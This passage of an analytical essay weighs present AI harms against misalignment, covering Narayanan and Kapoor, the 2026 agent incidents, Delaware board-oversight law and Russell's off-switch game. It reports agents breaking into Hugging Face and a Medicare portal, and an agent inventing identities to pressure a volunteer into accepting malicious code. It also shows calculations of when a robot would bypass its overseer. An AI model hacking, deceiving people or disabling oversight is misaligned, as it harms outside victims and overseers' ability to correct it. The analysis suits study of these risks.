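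Narayanan and Kapoor begin their account of control by distinguishing capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They write that people who fear superintelligence assume very capable systems will gain power, and therefore try to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers already have methods for this. Under "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and audits and monitoring catch faults before or during use. The two authors doubt that having a person approve every decision would help much, because the reviewer tends to start approving decisions without examining them, much as Cigna's doctors did.

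Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's paper clip machine. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with minor ones, so a machine that took instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled anything that mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press are much more important if AI is a normal technology.

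None of this is an argument against regulating present harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, points out that the reasoning does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

### Harm already seen and harm not yet seen

Documenting a harm shows that it is real, but not that it is larger than a harm nobody has seen yet. McGee (2026) observes in *Here Comes 'Death by AI'* that more than 3,000 people are likely to die in car crashes on an ordinary day, while almost certainly nobody will die from the actions of an AI agent, excluding military uses and suicides that may be linked to chatbots. If governments set priorities by documented deaths alone, they would work on road safety and leave most of AI alone, including the discriminatory software that worries people who put present harms first.

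People who hold this view would reject that conclusion with good reason, because they also care about injustice, who bears the harm, and whether it is spreading. But anyone who treats the spread of a harm as a reason to act is already giving weight to future harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply more carefully by separating two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurement settled the matter. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade depends instead on choices that people have yet to make, so no measurement can settle it now. Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment as the first kind of uncertainty, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is.

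The comparison with asteroid YR4 is a good argument for research, which they support. It is a weaker argument for putting misalignment risk last, since astronomers kept measuring YR4 because a 2 per cent chance of impact was too high to ignore. AI systems also differ from an asteroid because developers keep changing them, so a reassuring result about one model may not hold for the next.

### Whether talk of "rogue" AI shifts blame

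The 2023 statement's point about responsibility came up again in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations and headlines said they had "gone rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argued that such language is convenient for the companies because humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act on their own. He quoted Kate Crawford, who calls this "accountability laundering" and describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) made a similar complaint about the word.

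At least one company, Air Canada, has tried this defence. It argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, and lost. There is less evidence that talk of rogue agents changes whom the public blames, and Ahmed offers none. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that such talk did not protect OpenAI much. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor write that technology workers outside AI mostly blame the incidents on the companies' ineptitude and negligence. Australian politicians questioned OpenAI's executive and did not treat the agent as the culprit.

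There is also a factual dispute about what the agents did. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC, in remarks that Ahmed quotes, that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". People did set the task. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent under test tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve the code, and the volunteer refused. According to the institute, this happened "without specific prompting". People are responsible for giving the agent a goal and internet access, but nobody had told it to deceive the volunteer.

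Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that a laboratory can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. OpenAI left its agents unattended for days, and they broke into another company because their training had rewarded them for reaching objectives. A tiger's escape does not excuse the zoo that kept it. In law and in ordinary morality, a company can be at fault for building or releasing a misaligned system and failing to contain it.

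Several people who blame OpenAI are also alarmed by the technology. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, said in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that he was most worried by how little OpenAI had watched its agents. A former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, faults the company for responding inadequately to three warnings and says the agents were neither sentient nor "simply a tool".

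Those who suspect the companies' motives can answer that fear benefits the laboratories even when the laboratories accept some blame. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* notes that a controlled slowdown would help the leaders keep their advantage just as the two top American laboratories prepare to go public. Its author also recommends describing what the programs did, not what they "wanted". He finds that this removes the misleading language but leaves a real problem, because agents often do unacceptable things that their programmers could not predict.

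Loi and colleagues made a related criticism in 2025. They wrote that fear of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term, because either the systems stay controllable and profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. That may still be true of talk about extinction, but it no longer holds for concern about misaligned agents, since OpenAI now spends heavily on searching its logs to find out what its agents did.

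### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

The normal-technology argument depends on predictions, so events can support or weaken it. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepts that the economy has so far behaved as one would expect if AI were a normal technology, with average growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent.

The two authors also made narrower predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion experiments in which people merely report a changed opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They also admit that they have not settled how large a gap would count as outperforming, so any result could be disputed.

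Their record on safety is worse, as they acknowledge. In their September 2026 essay, they write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast agents could improve at hacking because they underplayed how uneven AI abilities are across fields.

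The first of these admissions weakens the answer to the paper clip story, which was that bad behaviour does little harm during testing, when engineers can still correct it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them with something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their larger claim of continuity has held up. They had expected problems to emerge gradually, giving institutions time to respond. The agents' behaviour did become public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely.

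This evidence, like the incident databases, omits what nobody notices. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many similar events have gone unnoticed. The former OpenAI worker writes in DT Next that Anthropic and Meta discovered their own incidents only after OpenAI's became public. OpenAI also missed the Medicare break-in at first. Small early failures are useful warnings only if companies find them, and in these cases the companies were slow to look.

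Another objection is that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first without AI being similar to earlier technologies, as *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues. The objection is logically sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that past technologies are the best guide available until specific evidence suggests otherwise. The speed at which agents learned to hack is some evidence that past technologies are a poor guide, though only in one field.

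The 2023 statement made no dated forecast that anyone could score, but it called the letter's risks hypothetical and its digital minds imaginary. The 2026 incidents show that software can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal in a way its operators never intended, though they do not show that AI systems have minds. Hugging Face and Services Australia are now among the victims of present harms. Someone who puts present harms first therefore has reason to work on misalignment too, at least in the form it has already taken.

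### Existing tools, resilience and restriction

One of the strongest arguments for putting present harms first is that tools for addressing them already exist. A legislature can require companies to disclose their training data. AlgorithmWatch is developing methods for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation involves a range of people in examining which rights a system could violate. Neither measure needs a scientific discovery, whereas nobody has shown how to align a system much more capable than its makers.

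Many of these tools are unused or exist only on paper, as the withdrawn European liability directive and Cigna's claim reviews illustrate. Supporters of this view can fairly blame a lack of political will, but that is also part of the problem with misaligned agents. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had used them, though they warn that controlling more capable agents will require further research.

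For dangers that nobody can yet measure, they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write deceptive emails. The chatbot cannot reliably distinguish a fraudulent message from an advertisement, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or let the criminal through. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. The two authors expect similar defences to limit the damage from misaligned systems.

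They contrast this with nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Bans on openly released models and licensing requirements would leave a few companies in charge, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone who depends on it. They concede that spreading AI widely, which guards against concentrated power, could also release a system that nobody can control. Most of their proposals avoid this trade-off, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would pursue the riskier ones, such as promoting open models, cautiously and be ready to change course.

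Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and used automated tools that found weaknesses far faster than any human could, while governments did not restrict access to computers.

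They acknowledge that resilience has drawbacks. During the worst period, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Resilience also needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and they doubt that the American federal government is good at this. Their preferred policy therefore relies on competent administration, and emergency powers become tempting when that is lacking.

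The incidents have also weakened one argument for this view. In 2025 the two authors argued that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to give defenders an advantage, and that restricting the tools would be counterproductive unless this changed. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that agents would take away that advantage, and they called for urgent action.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria allow firm rules on developers. A law requiring OpenAI to contain and monitor its agents would respond to harm that has happened, burden the company responsible and pass through a legislature. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to slow reckless development. But unlike many safety researchers, they would put additional money into control before alignment. They also oppose broad limits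 on who may have powerful models. Their opposition is easier to defend for harms from which a society can recover than for irreparable ones.

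## The view that AI failures are a risk for company boards

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would be safer if its developers governed themselves better. Many corporate lawyers and investors want something similar from the much larger group of companies that use AI, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and employers. They argue that one bad system can cost a company so much in lawsuits, fines and lost customers that its directors must monitor the risk themselves.

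Managers run a company from day to day, and shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise them. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executive pay, approves major plans and decides how much risk the company should take. It usually meets only a few times a year, and most directors of a large listed company do not work there. They cannot test a claims model or read its code themselves, but they can ask whether anyone independent has tested it and insist on seeing the results every quarter. Unlike anyone who reports to the chief executive, they can also overrule a chief executive who wants to launch it anyway.

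### Why AI might need the board's attention

Companies that use AI remain subject to ordinary laws on discrimination, privacy, insurance and consumer protection, as the Air Canada case showed. They can also face legal action over what they tell investors. In May 2026, Delaware's senior business judge ruled in a fraud case about exaggerated AI capabilities. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a company could be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

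Software also repeats its errors. A hypothetical health insurer employs 200 doctors, who each decide 2,000 requests for treatment a year. If one doctor misunderstands the rule on physiotherapy, the mistake affects only the requests he decides, and the insurer can handle it as a personnel problem. If the insurer builds the same mistake into a model that screens all 400,000 requests, patients everywhere can lose treatment at once, and the insurer can face a class action.

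Many companies buy their AI from vendors and cannot inspect what they bought. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) cites a September 2026 IBM survey in which 54 per cent of executives acknowledged gaps in their company's governance of the AI of its main suppliers and partners, and only 21 per cent monitored such AI continuously. Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on competent experts, but law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that this may not protect a board that hands everything to a vendor's system and never asks whether the system can still be trusted.

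Managers also have reasons to deploy AI quickly. IBM (2026) earlier surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April. Four in five felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the company with AI, while 11 per cent felt prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year, according to CIO Dive. Seventy per cent said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings may have left by the time the lawsuits arrive, but the board can change how it calculates the bonus.

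These are good reasons for directors to care about AI failures, but not necessarily to make AI a separate agenda item. A board would notice the faulty model if it regularly reviewed how many patients the insurer wrongly refuses, but might miss it if it reviewed a list of AI projects instead.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges largely decide what duties directors have. The duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, is named after a 1996 case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Under an older precedent, directors had little need to look for wrongdoing unless something made them suspicious. In approving a settlement, Chancellor William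 Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings such problems to their attention. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) on TheCorporateCounsel.net quotes him as also calling the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and set out two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up any system for reporting or control, or they can consciously fail to monitor the one they have, for example by ignoring a clear warning (a "red flag"). The shareholders lost because the board had a reasonable reporting system, even though the bank had paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions.

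The court also classed the breach as disloyalty to the company rather than carelessness. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large companies do, but not for disloyalty. Gross negligence is therefore not enough, and a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak. Three people died, and a recall of all its products nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports the shareholders' claim that the board had no food safety committee, no regular meetings devoted to food safety, and no rule requiring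 managers to report to it on the subject.

Blue Bell's directors answered that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, holding that nominal compliance with regulations does not show that a board monitors safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. Managers could decide whether to mention food safety in their briefings, which the court found inadequate for a risk central to the business. Lawyers who want AI on the board's agenda rely heavily on this case, because a growing number of companies could not operate without their AI systems.

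In the 2023 McDonald's case, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for business disputes, extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers below the board. It allowed a claim that the head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area and includes telling the board about red flags. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem.

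Delaware judges also separate legal risk from business risk. A board has wide freedom to decide how fast to grow, what to spend on security or which supplier to trust, and no Delaware court has yet held directors liable merely for monitoring such business risks badly. But a board may not break the law on purpose. The most extreme oversight claims allege that it did, as in a case about the coal company Massey, where a judge found it conceivable that the company's leaders had knowingly put profit above mine safety laws.

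Most suits fail before trial. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, as derivative suits, and must normally ask the board to sue first. They can skip this step only if they show, with specific facts, that too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability to judge the request fairly. The facts usually come from minutes and board papers that shareholders have a right to inspect. An $8 billion claim against Meta's leaders went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first claim of its kind against a public company's director to reach trial.

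### The Boeing dismissal of August 2026

This duty has been at issue twice at the aircraft maker Boeing. After crashes of two of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and appoint directors who understood the subject.

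In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back. Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026.

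By then Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the reports these meetings produced. Zurn replied that extensive reporting is good practice and that the shareholders were treating it as evidence of disloyalty. She accepted Boeing's argument that calling everything a red flag would make the term meaningless.

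Zurn also found faults in particular warnings. Some concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent formal notices, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about. Reports of unapproved parts and loose debris had no connection to the missing bolts. The most striking warning was about workers who wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. Managers told the board that this problem had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Because the managers were still working on it, she did not think the board had to step in.

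Her conclusion is open to criticism because the board had heard about inexperienced workers, repairs to defective parts and poor record-keeping. The accident involved these same problems, as workers with no experience of opening door plugs repaired defective rivets and kept no record of removing the bolts. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see a narrower approach than in other recent rulings. They contrast it with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which the court let a claim proceed because the directors had delayed ending an illegal practice for a year and a half while they looked for ways to replace the income.

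There is also a good argument for Zurn's approach. If shareholders could use every frank report against the directors, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. That would be especially bad with AI, since the people it harms often do not know what happened.

The dismissal should give little reassurance to a board whose reporting system exists only on paper. Boeing's directors met, read the reports and sent members to inspect a factory after the accident. A company whose AI committee never meets would be closer to Blue Bell. But the ruling protects directors who make an effort, whatever the results. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record how they engage with reported risks, and Wachtell Lipton, another law firm, describes documented good-faith effort as protection against liability (2026). Such a record could look the same whether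 directors questioned a faulty model closely or approved the slides without scrutiny.

### How the duty would apply to an insurer

Suppose the health insurer in the earlier example uses a vendor's model to screen its 400,000 requests a year. The insurer refuses 40,000 of them, 8,000 wrongly. Only 400 patients appeal, and independent reviewers overturn 300 of those refusals. Two years later, regulators and patients' lawyers discover the problem, the insurer pays $200 million in fines and settlements, and its shareholders sue the directors to recover the money.

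The shareholders would have a strong case if the board had no way of monitoring whether the company decided insurance claims lawfully. Deciding claims lawfully is central to an insurer's business, and the directors could not defend themselves by pointing to state inspections of the company. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that the same argument helped the plaintiffs against Teligent, a drug maker, in 2025, when the court refused to dismiss oversight claims.

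The shareholders could also win if the directors knew about illegal refusals and tolerated them. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not software, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. If the board learned from an internal audit that the model was making these decisions alone, but kept using it for 18 months while looking for other savings, the case would resemble Regions Bank. If the chief medical officer had seen the audit and hidden it, the shareholders would have a claim against her under the McDonald's ruling and a weaker one against the directors.

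After the Boeing ruling, the directors would probably win the suit if a committee of theirs had reviewed wrongful refusals every quarter and heard each time that managers were retraining the model, even if the number of wrongful refusals never fell. They might also win if they had relied on lawyers who told them that the model was legal. In October 2026 the court dismissed a suit against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company that had completed a merger against the European Commission's orders. The directors had taken extensive legal advice, and Europe's highest court later held that the Commission had no jurisdiction. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) explains that the judge saw a business decision made under legal uncertainty. Much of the law on AI is uncertain, so directors could use this defence often, but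 it would not help them where a statute is as clear as California's.

The most difficult case is when nobody warns the board. Managers might tell directors that 99 per cent of patients accept the insurer's refusals, when the figure shows only that 400 of 40,000 appealed. Matera points out that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning they never received. The problem is worse when the company also uses AI to detect compliance problems, because the software then affects which problems are flagged.

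He suggests that boards should watch for signs that the monitoring itself is failing, such as a sudden drop in alerts or a conflict between the software's results and outside complaints. In the example, the sign would be that reviewers overturned three-quarters of the refusals they examined. Patients with good cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for all refusals, but it is reason enough to check a random sample of the rest. Directors who saw the figure and did nothing would run some risk of liability. Those who never thought to ask for it would probably not be liable if they had some kind of monitoring system, because their failure would be negligence rather than bad faith.

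### The first suits about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. This still appears to be true in early December, so how a court would treat such a claim can only be inferred. A Delaware court came close in 2024, when a shareholder accused a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The court dismissed the suit because he had not shown that asking the board to act would have been futile, and it did not decide what a board must do about AI, according to Law360's *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile* (2024).

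The most prominent current suit was filed in California on 11 November 2026. Phil Rosen, a shareholder of Google's parent company Alphabet, sued 13 of its directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. He accuses them of letting Google train its AI on pirated books, copied images and music, and recordings of people's voices, while telling investors that it developed AI responsibly. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes claims for breach of duty, unjust enrichment and misleading statements to shareholders before votes. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages, the return of executive pay and better board oversight of copyright and privacy compliance.

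Nobody has tested these allegations in court, and Alphabet had not responded by late November. The case also concerns how a company built its AI, so it would have little direct bearing on an insurer or employer that buys a finished system. Rosen mainly accuses Alphabet's leaders of adopting an unlawful strategy, which makes the case closer to Massey than to Blue Bell and harder to prove. American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is legal, and Alphabet's directors may answer, as Illumina's did, that they made a judgment about uncertain law. Rosen's allegation that Google used pirated copies is harder to explain that way.

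The suit shows why some shareholders go to court instead of just voting against the directors. According to the complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Page holds 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, so together they can outvote all the other shareholders.

Other investors have brought similar suits. Apple's directors have faced one over copyrighted training material since August (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In early December, a shareholder sued Oracle's board in Delaware, accusing it of concealing the risks of its spending on data centres (Corso, 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*). The Oracle suit is about whether an investment will pay off, not about harm caused by an AI system, and "AI risk" in a list of shareholder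 suits can refer to either.

### What companies, investors and insurers do

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk to investors in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The increase shows that the companies' lawyers take the subject seriously, but it is weaker evidence that their boards do, because a company can add a general paragraph about AI to its annual report just to protect itself against later claims that it concealed the risk.

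Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors how to vote at shareholder meetings, introduced a policy on AI for meetings from 2025. It generally does not judge directors on AI oversight if nothing has gone wrong, but it may recommend voting against the directors responsible if poor oversight or management of AI has already caused material harm to shareholders. Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing a standard set of recommendations in 2027, which will leave more of the judgment to its clients.

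Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI liabilities. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude these liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which writes standard insurance terms, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would also apply to the insurance that pays directors' legal costs and settlements. Insurers paid the 2021 Boeing settlement, but a director whose policy excluded AI could have to pay personally, and would have a strong reason to ask what the company's models were doing. The filings do not show how many companies have accepted such terms, or how many insurers will sell AI cover at a higher price.

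IBM's September 2026 survey is the most detailed evidence on how organisations respond to AI incidents. Eighty per cent of the executives said an AI incident (an agent failure, exposed data, a wrong decision or a security breach) had reached their board or top management in the past year. Only 40 per cent of the affected organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. If deployment outpaced governance, 56 per cent of respondents said they would continue deploying within agreed risk limits, and about a third said they would wait.

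Ninety-eight per cent of the companies had formally made someone at board level responsible for AI risk, and 26 per cent had a separate board committee for it. But when IBM's researchers asked who is accountable for harm done by an agent, just 17 per cent gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Only 37 per cent had given their board a formal estimate of what gaps in AI governance could cost. A board without such an estimate has little basis for deciding which "agreed risk limits" are acceptable.

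These figures need some caution. According to the Korean report *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최 2026), the survey covered 3,221 executives at companies with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, between 14 and 24 September. It did not cover the United States, so it does not describe most companies under Delaware law. IBM, which commissioned the survey, sells software and advice for governing AI, so it gains if executives believe their governance is inadequate. The question also combined the board with top management, so an incident that went no further than the chief technology officer counts towards the 80 per cent, although the case for board oversight depends on distinguishing the two.

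The 60 per cent who did not change their policy may not have been negligent. Some incidents are minor, and a company can fix a faulty model without rewriting its rules. The survey would be more alarming if it had shown the same failures recurring. It does support the lawyers' more modest point that giving a director responsibility for AI is much easier than deciding who must act when a system fails.

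### Whom the duty protects

Critics can object that all this protects shareholders and not the people AI systems harm. If Rosen wins damages, Alphabet gets the money. The journalists and audiobook narrators who say Google used their voices have had to bring their own suit under an Illinois privacy law, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The money from the 2021 Boeing settlement also went to the company. The crash victims' families received compensation through Boeing's agreements with the Justice Department, including another $444.5 million under a 2025 agreement.

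Supporters of board oversight reply that its purpose is prevention. A board can stop an insurer's faulty model long before a court could rule on it, and patients who are never refused treatment do not need compensation. Shareholder suits can also produce reforms that outsiders would want, as when Boeing had to create a board committee for safety. Directors have access to internal figures that patients and regulators may never see. Although directors owe their duty to the company, that duty gives them a reason to protect outsiders when harming them would cost the company money.

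The reply is convincing only when harming the people affected costs the company money. In the insurer example, 300 of the 8,000 patients whom the company wrongly refused had the decision reversed. If nobody had discovered the other 7,700 cases, the company would have saved money on them, and its shareholders would have had no loss to sue over. Patients who do not know why they lost their treatment, or cannot afford a lawyer, do not add to the board's risk. The duty does not apply to public agencies, so nobody could have brought a Caremark claim over Robodebt.

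Directors' accountability therefore depends heavily on laws that give the injured person rights. California's rule on medical decisions makes refusals by software alone illegal, so an insurer's directors may not knowingly allow them. Without the rule, directors could more easily treat the model's error rate as a business matter on which judges defer to them. A legislature could strengthen the directors' duty by making insurers publish how often reviewers overturn their refusals, since directors would then find it hard to claim that they had never seen the figure.

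## Russell and Bengio on why misalignment is the greater danger

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yoshua Bengio think misalignment is the greater danger because nobody might be able to repair a mistake made with a system more capable than its makers. Courts, regulators and boards can deal with an insurer's faulty model because people can correct it or switch it off once they notice the harm. Russell and Bengio's argument does not depend on misalignment doing more damage at present than false arrests or wrongful debts.

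### Russell on fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

A badly stated objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. Suppose a city tells its traffic software to minimise drivers' journey times and forgets to mention pedestrians. A weak program takes a few seconds off each pedestrian crossing. A much stronger one never gives pedestrians a green light, because traffic flows best that way. Russell explained in 2014 that if an objective covers only some of the things a machine can affect, a strong optimiser will often push the others to extremes for even a small gain. His book describes a future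 machine that is told to reverse ocean acidification and succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

A city official could still turn off the traffic software. Russell's second step is to argue that a sufficiently capable machine has a reason to prevent this, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. If it ranks plans by how likely they are to deliver the coffee, a plan that includes disabling the switch can rank highest. The robot doesn't need to fear death to choose that plan, because staying switched on is an instrumental goal, a step that helps with almost any final goal.

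Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued in 2015 that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody built one in. He is right about much software. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did not plan and could not have represented its own shutdown. Russell's argument applies only to agents, meaning systems that plan towards an objective, can predict that people might stop them, and have some means of preventing it. Few such agents existed when he published the argument.

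### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. If a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something the person does not want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives a mathematical model of a robot that a human can switch off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's objective is the outcome that is best for the human. She knows how good the action would be for her, but the robot can only estimate this with probabilities.

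Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot asks a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

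Now suppose the human answers wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e, which adds 8(1 − e), and the bad one with probability e, which subtracts 4e. Asking her is therefore worth 8 − 12e.

| Human's error rate | Value of asking | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Ask |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Ask |
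| 33.3% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act |

A robot does better by deferring to a human only if she errs less than a third of the time. Above that rate, even a robot that cares only about her welfare has a reason to bypass her.

Real reviewers often err in one direction. A reviewer who approves every proposal lets all the bad actions through along with the good ones, so asking her is worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as not asking. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per claim, must have been close to this. If asking also takes time, the robot does better without her. A careless check would therefore remove the reason a machine of Russell's kind has to stay under control.

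The human also has to make fewer errors as the robot grows more confident, or the robot will stop deferring. If the robot in the example gives the action a 0.99 probability of being good, acting at once has an expected value of 9.7, and asking a human with error rate e has one of 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time, and few of the reviewers in the automation bias experiments could have been that accurate.

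Bypassing a poor judge can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a well-intentioned robot that is overconfident can also ignore a good overseer. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 0.99 probability of being good when the true probability is 0.8, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and about 9.4 for asking, so it acts. The true expected values are 4 for acting and 7.4 for asking.

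### Objections to Russell's remedy

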